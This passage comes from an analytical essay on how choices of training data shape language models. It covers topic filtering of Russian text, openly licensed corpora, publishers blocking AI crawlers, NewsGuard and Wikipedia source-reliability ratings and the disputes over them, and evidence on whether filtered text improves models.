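The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Tilde therefore sorted the documents into 200 clusters, using a statistical method based on which words tend to occur together. It deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

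Bergmanis and colleagues cite Russian law to justify treating Russian differently. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and another law restricts what they can publish about LGBT people. Russian text on these subjects therefore overrepresents the state's position. This is a strong argument against treating the unfiltered text as a fair sample of Russian opinion.

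State control of the media is a weaker argument for deleting whole subjects from training data than for deleting state-controlled outlets. The filter used by Bergmanis and colleagues removes an exiled journalist's report on the war along with a ministry's, and a gay Russian's account of his life along with an attack on him. They acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, for example from forums. The model can still learn about the war from text in other languages, but its Russian answers may depend on how Ukrainian or Latvian writers describe the war.

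The justification also relies on the claim that the other languages in the corpus come from places where people can publish a range of views on these subjects. Li and colleagues' data cast doubt on this. Of the state media pages they found, nearly all of Serbia's, all of Hungary's and most of Turkey's came from controlled outlets. TildeOpen covers all three countries' languages, but only Russian text was filtered by topic.

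Nobody knows whether the filter worked, because Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a comparison model without it, which would have been expensive, or test the finished model for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. A more precise method would be to search for scripted passages, as Waight and colleagues did, and remove only those. That would catch copies on unlisted sites and spare most independent writing on the same subjects, but it would require a collection of the scripts and might delete articles that quote them critically.

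### Whose list of state media?

Tilde's website filter relies partly on bans by the European Union and Latvia, which have sided against Russia over the war in Ukraine. The list of banned outlets therefore reflects those governments' viewpoint as well as the outlets' conduct. Bergmanis and colleagues say that complying with the bans is a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But they describe the sanctions as prohibiting the broadcast and distribution of the outlets' content, which doesn't obviously cover training a model on an archived copy. Tilde also uses blacklists of its own, which are an editorial choice.

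Using an independent organisation's list would reduce this problem but not remove it. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from its independent group to its controlled one. As a result, 58.3% of the American state media pages in English that Li and colleagues had collected, about nine million, counted as controlled, including articles from years when the database classed the agency as independent. The database also classifies Al Jazeera as state-controlled. A developer who removed every controlled outlet would lose all these outlets, although some report on countries whose own press is censored. Commercial reliability ratings involve similar judgements.

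These objections are reasons to choose and publish a list carefully, but they don't make the unfiltered corpus neutral. If Tilde had kept all the Russian text, Russia's censors would have had more influence over what the model learned. Critics can dispute an outlet's place on the European Union's list because the list is public, but they have no way to inspect articles that Russian journalists were afraid to publish.

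### Retrieving from rival state media

Developers could also keep one side's state media and add state media from the other side. Li and colleagues tested this for retrieval, using 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, in the languages of the countries involved. In one version, the system retrieved articles only from the state media of the country whose language the question used. In another, it searched the state media of all the claimants together.

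Retrieving from one country's media moved answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments often use to address foreigners. With those articles, two of the models agreed with the reference answer more than twice as often in the language of the country that controls a territory as in its rivals' languages. Retrieving from all the claimants' media together reduced this gap and made every model's answers more consistent across languages.

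Li and colleagues also report that state media made answers less factual. Retrieval from state media reduced agreement with the reference answers in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two, whereas retrieval from Wikipedia raised it in seven of eight. But the reference answers came from Wikipedia, which gives it an advantage, and ownership of a disputed territory isn't a simple matter of fact. Combining rival state media made the models more consistent but produced the lowest agreement with the reference answers.

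Combining sources also doesn't guarantee balance when one government publishes far more than another. Li and colleagues analysed 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state media and 4,066 from Ukrainian state media. On most topics related to Crimea, 95–99% of the statements they extracted came from the Russian side. An article from one side said the peninsula had "rejoined Russia", while one from the other said Russia had annexed it. A system that searched both countries' articles without adjusting for volume would find many more written from Russia's viewpoint.

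## Models trained only on permitted text

Copyright can also narrow a corpus, because most recent writing is protected. Copying it without permission is legally risky, and buying permission is expensive. The American legal scholar Amanda Levendowski (2018) argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* that this steers AI developers towards text that is easy to get and unlikely to bring a lawsuit, which she calls "biased, low-friction data". That text is a poor sample of what people write, and systems trained on it pick up its slant.

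Her main example is the Enron emails. In 2003 an American regulator posted online 1.6 million messages between employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that had collapsed amid fraud. The emails are not in the public domain, but former employees are very unlikely to sue. Researchers have therefore used them for years to train spam filters and other systems, even though the staff of one energy company are not a representative sample of how people write.

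Books in the public domain carry no copyright risk, but when Levendowski wrote, most American public-domain works dated from before 1923, when published authors were wealthier, whiter and more Western than they are now. A model trained only on those books would learn "queer" as a word for strange and as an insult, but not as a name people have since claimed for themselves. Wikipedia is modern and free to copy, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women (a later analysis put the figure at 16.1%). Its English edition had nearly 4,000 words on the American football player Rob Gronkowski and no article on Stanleyetta Titus, one of the first women admitted to the New York bar.

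Levendowski proposes that courts treat training as fair use, so that developers can add copyrighted works to dilute the biased text or fill particular gaps. *Fair Learning*, a Texas Law Review article, similarly argues that broad access to training data would make AI systems "better, safer, and fairer". Fast Forward Labs' *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response to a draft of Levendowski's article, accepts her legal analysis but argues that she overstates the benefits, since recent textbooks may be no less biased than Wikipedia.

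One of Levendowski's own examples supports that objection. After licensing content from several news agencies, Google trained word2vec, a tool that represents word meanings as numbers, on news articles. The tool learned the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker." Recent professional writing therefore also has biases, though a model trained on it would learn the current meaning of "queer."

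Another reply to Levendowski is that developers can pay for text they can't freely copy. She doubted that newcomers could afford to, while IBM had entered a $50 million partnership for data on cancer and Facebook could train on its own users' posts. A licensing market for news has since developed, but News Corp's contract with OpenAI alone is reportedly worth more than $250 million. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) cites an estimate that paying even low wages to the people who wrote a pretraining corpus would cost billions of dollars. Licences can therefore fill the gap for a few rich companies, but a university has to copy without permission or use free text.

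### What an openly licensed corpus contains

Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, a corpus of 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, to test how much can be done with free text. All of it is meant to be either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. A newspaper that lets others reprint its articles but forbids changes or commercial use doesn't qualify.

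Finding permitted text takes judgement, because people often repost other people's work under licences they have no right to grant. For web pages, the researchers searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons licences, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537.

They then filtered the collection down to 1.8 terabytes, removing most text in languages other than English. To decide how often to repeat each source, they trained small models on the larger ones separately and favoured those whose models did well on standard tests. The resulting mix trained Comma v0.1-1T, a model with seven billion parameters:

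| Kind of text | Share of training tokens | Period or main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 34% | Mostly open-access papers from 1970 to 2024 |
| Online questions and discussions | 20% | Stack Exchange, the software site GitHub, and technical chat since 2004 |
| Computer code | 13% | Openly licensed software |
| Wikis | 10% | Wikipedia and its sister sites as of March 2025, and many smaller wikis |
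| Creative Commons web pages | 9% | Crawls from 2013 to 2024 |
| Government and legal documents | 9% | American patents since 1782, court decisions, and British parliamentary debates since 1918 |
| Public-domain books | 2% | Mostly published before 1929 |
| Textbooks and academic books | 2% | Open-access publishers |
| News sites | 0.04% | 20 outlets |

Levendowski's worry about old books hardly applies here, because they make up so little of the mix. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile, before filtering, dates from 2020 or later. Code made up 63% of that unfiltered collection, so much of the recent text may be software.

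The corpus has little current reporting or opinion. Its news outlets include Global Voices, the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service, two Indian fact-checking sites and Fides, a Catholic missionary news agency, but no major national newspaper. Comma trained on each of the outlets' articles six times. Even with that repetition, it trained on about 38 times as much text from British parliamentary records as from these outlets. Wikinews and some of the Creative Commons web pages add a little more news.

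An open licence also doesn't show that an outlet is editorially independent. The 20 outlets include both Meduza, a Russian newsroom in exile, and Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. A commercial newspaper loses income by giving its articles away, but a government that wants its account to spread has good reason to make its articles free to reuse.

This corpus could include a court ruling on the pickets or a Wikipedia article about the parcel depot strike, but neither newspaper's report unless the newspaper adopted an open licence. The model might still learn that the strike happened, but mainly from judges and encyclopedia editors rather than the people who were there.

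Other developers have defined permission differently. According to Kandpal and colleagues, whose Common Pile competes with KL3M, KL3M excludes text under the licence that Wikipedia uses, which requires anyone who adapts a text to share the result on the same terms. This rule is stricter than those of the Common Pile and Common Corpus, and it produced the least varied of the three corpora. KL3M's three terabytes consist almost entirely of government documents. Common Corpus, at 7.4 terabytes, accepts roughly the same licences as the Common Pile and covers more languages, but has much less English. It also takes text from OpenAlex, a research index that Kandpal and colleagues avoided because its licence information is often wrong.

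### How well the models perform

To compare the corpora, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on Comma's mix outscored those trained on KL3M and Common Corpus on all seven tests. A model trained on FineWeb, which consists of ordinary web text, did best on most tests. The model trained on Comma's mix scored highest on ARC and MMLU, which test scientific and academic knowledge, but much lower than the FineWeb model on three tests of common sense.

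One of those three is HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Restricting a corpus to open licences therefore removes much ordinary writing about daily life, as well as news.

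At full size, Comma v0.1-1T beat models of the same size and training length, including the first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at code. A version trained for twice as long was competitive with Llama 2. The comparison models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Comma models on most tests.

The supply of permitted text is a serious limit. Comma's mix contains only about 460 billion tokens before repetition, and Qwen3's training run was nearly 80 times that length. The longer Comma run repeated some sources up to 16 times. A developer can't close that gap by buying more computers, though people publish more openly licensed text every year.

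Kandpal and colleagues measured the models' skill but not their viewpoints. Their tests have correct answers or require working code, and none covers how a model describes a strike or which policies it supports. Researchers could test Comma and Llama on the 239 policy statements from the study of open corpora, but differences in the developers' training methods might also affect the results. The small models would be better subjects because they differ only in their training text. To measure truthfulness and stereotypes, researchers would also need alternatives to two standard tests, TruthfulQA and CrowS-Pairs, because the Common Pile includes material from both.

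### Which sites refuse AI crawlers

Some developers define permitted text more loosely and include any page whose site does not refuse AI crawlers. Most of this text is still under copyright, but there is far more of it.

Blocking AI crawlers became common in 2023. That autumn, the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT's responses change* cited a survey in which almost half of 1,148 news publishers blocked at least one. Practice varied by country, and OK Diario appeared to be the only large Spanish outlet that blocked them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, found that by April 2024 such restrictions covered 5–7% of the tokens in three major web corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma (reported in Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025).

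The sites that refuse are not a random sample. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Archived copies of the files show how the gap developed:

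| Sites refusing the crawler | September 2023 | May 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable sites, OpenAI's GPTBot | 16.3% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Misinformation sites, GPTBot | 2.2% | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Reputable sites, Common Crawl's CCBot | 4.8% | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| Misinformation sites, CCBot | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Refusals of GPTBot levelled off after the first year, but refusals of Common Crawl kept rising. The Common Crawl refusals matter more to universities and small companies, which often rely on its data instead of running their own crawlers.

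Suppose 90% of the news pages in a crawl come from reputable sites and 10% from misinformation sites, and the sites that refuse crawling are of average size. If the developer excludes sites that refused CCBot in May 2025, about 46.5 of every 90 reputable pages remain, and 9.7 of every 10 misinformation pages. The misinformation sites' share rises from 10% to about 17%, even though they supply slightly fewer pages. A company that buys licences can restore some of the reputable pages, so the loss of reliability falls mainly on developers who respect refusals and can't afford to pay.

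Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training data, so nobody knows whether real corpora have shifted this much. A developer could use the same ratings to remove the misinformation sites, which would fix the proportions but not restore the missing journalism.

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites is also smaller when measured by which sites actually block crawlers. The researchers requested each site's homepage under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. Under another name, Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Most misinformation sites that blocked both names had no matching rule in robots.txt. Some may use security services that automatically block unfamiliar crawlers. A developer that obeys robots.txt and can't get past these blocks would therefore lose more misinformation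 than robots.txt alone would exclude.

Blocking by publishers may also affect political balance, since left-leaning outlets block OpenAI's training crawler more often than right-leaning ones do. The comparison of reputable and misinformation sites can't show how much of this difference is due to reliability, because its reputable group includes only outlets rated as scientific, centrist, or leaning slightly left or right.

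### What models lose without those sites

Fan and colleagues tested how honouring sites' refusals affects language models by training models with and without text from the sites that refuse. From FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, they removed every document from a site that blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. Common Crawl, which collected the pages, had obeyed each site's rules when it visited, but many sites had added refusals since. Applying the January 2025 rules to the older pages removed 8% of the tokens.

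The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and health, but the overall mix of subjects and formats barely changed. The share of news articles fell a little, and the share of personal blogs rose. A corpus can lose many leading newspapers without changing much overall because news is only a small part of it.

The researchers then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained without the refusing sites averaged 42.8%. But the tests were not very sensitive. On CommonsenseQA, a test with five answer choices per question, both models scored about 20%, no better than guessing. On a separate set of factual tests, the model trained without the refusing sites did worse on facts from tables and lists and on claims that people had altered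 to deceive a model.

Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if many more news publishers refused permission. They removed the articles of 1,158 publishers, another 4% of the tokens, from the already reduced corpus. News had therefore made up roughly a hundred times as large a share of this corpus as it does of Comma's mix. The model trained on the remaining text had an average score of 42.6%, and it did no worse on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time.

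Medical text was harder to replace. Fan and colleagues trained a model without the refusing sites, then added the missing medical pages near the end of training, which totaled 1.7 trillion tokens. The model scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, compared with 61.4% for a model that never got those pages. On factual claims about health and science, the scores were 46.9% and 44.5%. Adding the medical pages made no clear difference in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, so refusals may do more harm to models that train longer. The gains are small, though, and Fan and colleagues say they don't know how the effect changes with a model's size.

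The most direct test of what a newspaper contributes used 1,000 questions about facts in New York Times articles. The model trained on the full corpus answered 28.9% correctly, the one trained without the refusing sites 27.5%, and the one trained without any of the 1,158 publishers 27.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that honouring refusals deprives a model of some specific knowledge. That is plausible, but a difference this small could easily be chance with 1,000 questions.

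One reason for the small losses is that other sites repeat what newspapers publish. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens with a New York Times page. After the researchers removed the refusing sites, including the newspaper's own, 0.267% still did, and many of the matches they inspected were republished articles.

A republished newspaper article keeps its original framing, but a rewritten one may not, whether a model trains on the text or retrieves it. None of Fan and colleagues' tests would detect that loss. Their models would allow a fairly well-controlled test, because they are meant to differ only in which sites they trained on. Researchers could ask each model to write about strikes, then count how often it mentions workers, managers and officials.

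## Who rates the reliability of sources

The GPT-3 filter couldn't distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, so an AI company that wants to favour the reliable ones needs somebody to rate them. NewsGuard, a New York company founded by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz in 2018, pays journalists to score websites out of 100. Wikipedia's volunteer editors debate whether an outlet is reliable enough to cite in an article, and keep a public list of their conclusions.

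### How NewsGuard scores a website

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard concedes that this makes the scores less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites.

Suppose NewsGuard scored two outlets that covered the parcel depot strike: a regional newspaper that reported from the employer's office and a union newsletter that reported from the gate. Neither has published anything false. The newspaper fixes its mistakes by quietly editing articles, and it names its parent company only on its terms-of-service page. The newsletter has printed no corrections in the past year and names no editor, and its contributors sign with only their first names because they fear for their jobs.

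| Criterion | Points available | Newspaper | Union newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Corrects errors openly and regularly | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Handles news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 | 10 |
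| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Names its writers | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 77.5 |

(The newsletter carries no advertising, and NewsGuard can exempt an openly declared advocacy site from the opinion criterion. In both cases the site receives the points.)

Both outlets would be rated "Generally Credible", the band for scores from 75 to 99. The newspaper could reach 100 by publishing its corrections and moving its owner's name to a prominent page, but sending a reporter to the gate would not raise its score.

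A site can lose 12.5 points for selecting stories one-sidedly, but only if the selection advances a point of view that the site hasn't disclosed. A newspaper that always covered strikes from the employer's side could keep its points by describing itself as pro-business, and its readers would still hear nothing from the sorters. NewsGuard also penalises a site for leaving out evidence that overwhelmingly contradicts a claim, but that rule wouldn't apply here because the 84 injuries don't contradict the claim that 40,000 parcels were delayed.

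The weights have some odd effects. A site that fails the first criterion loses 22 points, and NewsGuard lists that failure as a reason to fail the second, in which case the site loses another 18. If it passed everything else, it would score 60, or "Credible with Exceptions". It would probably also lose the correction points, for leaving false claims uncorrected, and drop to 47.5. But a truthful site would score only 50 if it never printed a correction, hid its owner, editor and writers, left its advertising unlabelled and mixed news with opinion. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a site has published anything untrue.

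A NewsGuard analyst drafts each rating, and at least one senior editor and both chief executives review it. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment and includes any relevant reply in the published assessment. A publisher that still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website. The published process doesn't include an appeal to anyone outside the company.

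In practice, a publisher's best remedy for a poor rating is to change its practices. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved theirs after dealing with its analysts. It also admits a weakness in its last criterion, which takes five points from excellent newsrooms in dangerous countries when they withhold reporters' names for safety.

### How Wikipedia's editors reach a verdict

Wikipedia's editors rate sources through discussion rather than a points system. The site's list of perennial sources summarises their past discussions, and editors normally add an outlet after at least two substantial discussions about it or one formal request for comment. They base their arguments on a guideline that reliable sources should have a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking. In a formal request, an uninvolved editor then judges the consensus by weighing the arguments rather than counting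 votes.

Wikipedia editors' verdicts on sources run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable". Editors can also deprecate a source, as they did with the Daily Mail in 2017, which means that articles should almost never cite it. Some verdicts cover only certain subjects. By 2025, editors had rated Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science but generally reliable on most other news, a distinction that would be lost in a single score for the whole website.

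Most regional newspapers are not on the list, because people haven't argued about them often enough. Their absence doesn't count against them, and an editor who wants to cite the strike report can judge the newspaper by the general guideline.

Anyone can ask the editors to reconsider a verdict, including the outlet's own staff, who should disclose that they work there. The discussions are public, so critics can read the reasons for each verdict. But participants are self-selected, and surveys cited by Levendowski found that few of Wikipedia's editors are women. An outlet with friends among the regular participants also has an advantage unrelated to the written criteria.

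### Ratings inside AI products

NewsGuard licenses its ratings and its machine-readable feed of false claims to other companies. It launched its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, on June 23, 2026. According to NewsGuard (2026), the chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sources the company has rated as reliable, and half of the revenue goes to the publishers it cites. Subscriptions cost $6 a month.

NewsGuard excludes a source from the chatbot if the source promotes provably false claims, is operated by a hostile foreign adversary, or scores below 60. The rule on false claims excludes dishonest sites that could otherwise reach 60 through good disclosure. The rule on foreign adversaries depends on who runs an outlet rather than on its accuracy, and it requires a political judgement about which countries are hostile, much like the lists of state media that developers use to filter corpora.

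The union newsletter would easily score above the threshold of 60, but the chatbot could not use it until an analyst had rated it. For small outlets, the choice of which sites to rate may therefore matter more than the scores. Wikipedia's default is the opposite, so editors may cite a source that nobody has discussed.

The range within those limits is wide. The launch partners include the libertarian magazine Reason and the fact-checking site Snopes, which blocks most other AI companies' crawlers. NewsGuard also gave the chatbot 41 editorial safeguards, including one to report all sides of a story. That instruction could lead the chatbot to include the account of the strike given at the gate, but only if a rated source had published it.

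The chatbot creates a conflict of interest. A rating now helps determine whether a publisher can earn money from NewsGuard, and some publishers recruit subscribers for it in return for half the fees. NewsGuard therefore has a reason to keep a popular partner's score above 60. It discloses the arrangement, and there is no evidence that it has changed a score to favor a partner.

NewsGuard also advertises the chatbot by citing its own finding that 11 leading AI models spread false claims 35% of the time. The test prompts concerned controversial claims that NewsGuard had already debunked, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary news questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run jointly with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or didn't challenge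 a false premise. A page of search results failed only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. The test was lenient on search engines, so the chatbots' lower failure rate is more impressive.

Wikipedia's list affects language models indirectly, by influencing which newspapers Wikipedia articles cite. If editors deprecate a newspaper, models will learn less of its reporting through Wikipedia, though the newspaper's own pages can still enter a corpus. The size of this effect is unknown.

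### Agreement between raters

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. They then combined the sets into a single scale for 11,520 websites, using statistical estimates to fill in missing ratings. The agreement between the sets suggests that NewsGuard's scores do not merely reflect the quirks of its staff, and that researchers can expect broadly similar results whichever set they use.

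High agreement shows that the ratings are consistent, but raters who share a standpoint will also share its mistakes. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

score = outlet's quality + raters' shared standpoint + individual error

The correlation between two raters is then the fraction of the variation that comes from quality and the shared standpoint together. If quality accounts for 60% of the variation, the shared standpoint for 20% and error for 20%, the raters correlate at 0.80. They also correlate at 0.80 if quality accounts for 20% and the shared standpoint for 60%. But a rater's scores correlate with quality at 0.77 in the first case and only 0.45 in the second. Adding any number of raters with the same background would not show which case applies.

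Two organisations' ratings can be perfectly correlated and still lead a filter to exclude different outlets. If one organisation scores every outlet ten points lower than the other does, a filter with a threshold of 60 will exclude more outlets using the first organisation's scores.

Raters with different politics provide a better test. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake ones. With the two parties weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. That result is hard to explain by a viewpoint peculiar to journalists.

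However, the sites ranged from major newspapers to outright fabricators, which almost any sensible rater can tell apart. Raters would probably agree less about ordinary newspapers of differing politics, where most disputes arise. The public's ratings also became much less accurate when Pennycook and Rand left out people who had never heard of a site, which implies that people relied heavily on unfamiliarity as a reason for distrust. Distrusting unfamiliar sites works well on average because most fake sites are obscure, but it would count against an honest but obscure union newsletter.

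### The dispute over conservative outlets

Critics accuse NewsGuard of marking down conservative outlets for their politics. Andrew Ferguson, who has chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since January 2025, wrote before his appointment that NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard replies in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the conservative Washington Examiner higher than the liberal Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. NewsGuard also notes that the left-leaning Consortium News sued over its low rating. A court dismissed that case because the rating was protected opinion, so the dismissal doesn't show that the rating was correct.

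NewsGuard chose those three pairs itself. They rule out a blanket penalty on conservative outlets, but not a smaller one. Lower average scores for right-wing outlets wouldn't prove bias either, because outlets on one side may publish more falsehoods. A fair test would compare the scores of left-wing and right-wing outlets that are equally accurate by some independent measure.

Some evidence supports the defenders. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that conservative social media users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did. The gap remained when a politically balanced group of ordinary people rated the sites' quality, and even when only Republicans did, so liberal bias among raters can't fully explain it. But the finding concerns what people share, and doesn't establish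 that NewsGuard's score for any particular outlet is fair.

NewsGuard argues that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to post a correction. This argument is convincing for the criteria on corrections and ownership, but 40 of the 100 points depend on whether a site misleads people and handles information responsibly, and analysts decide which claims to check and which ones matter. If they checked claims about vaccines more often than claims about police shootings, the scores could be politically biased even if every verdict were right.

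### The FTC and NewsGuard

The FTC's legal case concerns advertising. Companies pay agencies to place their advertisements, and many want to keep them off disreputable sites. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against the agency Havas, which eight states joined, alleges that the six largest agencies agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor" that excluded sites carrying "misinformation". The FTC says that NewsGuard and similar groups promoted that label, and that many conservative publishers lost revenue. This argument doesn't depend on the ratings being wrong, because competing agencies can't legally agree to boycott a site even if it is unreliable.

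On May 20, 2025, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over documents going back to its founding, including its customers' names and its rating methods. That September, the FTC let the advertising agency Omnicom buy a rival on the condition that Omnicom not steer advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. The final order defined those viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

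By that definition, any reliability rating expresses a political viewpoint. The definition fits disputes where the facts are uncertain, but it also covers a judgement that a site invented a quotation. The FTC added the wording after several parties commented, including Newsmax, which has a low NewsGuard score.

NewsGuard asked the FTC to withdraw its demand in January 2026 and sued in February, calling the investigation retaliation for its journalism. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson answered that the investigation had 17 such demands outstanding, that the Omnicom order doesn't name NewsGuard, and that legal costs are a normal part of any inquiry. NewsGuard put its costs at nearly 30% of its revenue from the advertising service in question.

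In April, three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, accepted similar terms. Those agencies can still follow such ratings if an advertiser explicitly asks them to, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The FTC then dropped its demand for documents, telling the court it no longer needed them. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused NewsGuard a preliminary injunction because the company hadn't shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed.

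Havas settled in the summer, and the FTC now has orders covering all six agencies. By early October, appeal judges had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company had suffered, as Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal appears to be undecided.

Because the agencies settled, no court has tested whether the ratings are biased. The orders bind advertising agencies and don't stop an AI company from using NewsGuard's scores. But they give a company a reason to hesitate, since the regulator has treated using such ratings as political.

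### Congress and Wikipedia

Republicans in Congress have also questioned Wikipedia. On August 27, 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the encyclopedia. They asked for records about organised attempts to manipulate articles, particularly on Israel and on Russia's war in Ukraine, and for information identifying accounts that Wikipedia had disciplined. Their letter mainly concerned covert editing rather than source ratings.

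In a letter that October, Senator Ted Cruz objected that editors of the source list rated CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable but rated Fox News and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, much less favourably. The comparison is a fair reason to examine the editors' arguments, but like NewsGuard's three pairs, it can't show whether the ratings reflect political bias or differences in accuracy. Requests to identify editors may also lead volunteers who fear exposure to stop taking part in disputes over sources, leaving fewer people to decide them.

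### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of outlets in an hour, including small ones that no analyst has reviewed. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to score the credibility of news sites. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with human experts' rankings.

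A shared standpoint would produce this pattern. The models trained on overlapping text, so they may have absorbed the same reputations for outlets, and asking a second model for confirmation adds little. Larger models often declined to rate obscure sites for lack of information, while smaller ones were more likely to make up an answer. Neither response helps much with the regional newspaper, where an automatic rater would be most useful.

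By default, every model favoured liberal American outlets relative to the experts' ratings. Telling a model to answer as a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings strongly towards that party's outlets. If an AI company lets a model choose its own sources, a political lean in the training text could therefore affect which pages the model retrieves. Newer models may do better than these older ones, particularly if they can look up an outlet's record of corrections instead of relying on what they learned about its reputation in training.

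## Whether selected text makes models more truthful

People who say that selected text makes a model better may mean that it learns more facts, states fewer falsehoods or describes disputes more fairly. A model could improve in one of these ways but not the others. It might learn the date the parcel depot strike began and still repeat the rumour about armed guards, or it might make only accurate statements but leave out the 84 injuries. There is good evidence that filtering adds knowledge, much weaker evidence that it reduces falsehoods, and hardly any evidence about its effect on fairness.

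### Gains in knowledge

The cleanest test is to train two identical models on the same amount of text, one on filtered pages and one on unfiltered or lightly filtered pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports such a test for FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of pages that a classifier rated as educational. Three other works made similar comparisons: *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025), *TBDFiltering* (2026) and Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. The filtered text did better each time:

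| Filtered text | Compared with | Model and training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | 1.71 billion parameters, 350 billion tokens | MMLU rose from 33% to 37%, ARC from 46% to 57% |
| Ultra-FineWeb | FineWeb | 100 billion tokens | Higher on MMLU, ARC and two other tests, 0.15 points lower on HellaSwag |
| DCLM | RefinedWeb, the larger corpus that contains it | 1.6 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | Higher average on ten tests |
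| TBDFiltering's selection | A random sample of the same web datasets | Gemma 3 models, 172 billion tokens | Higher on eight tests |

The MMLU gain is larger than it looks. Random guessing scores about 25%, so the model went from eight points above chance to twelve.

*Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a newer educational filter and compares it with FineWeb-Edu. Every model trained on the same maths and code, which made up 30% of the training text, and only the rest differed. The models trained on the new selection scored higher by the end of training. On general tests such as HellaSwag, the best result came from mixing the new selection with DCLM. *SmolLM2* had reported a similar conclusion, settling on 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

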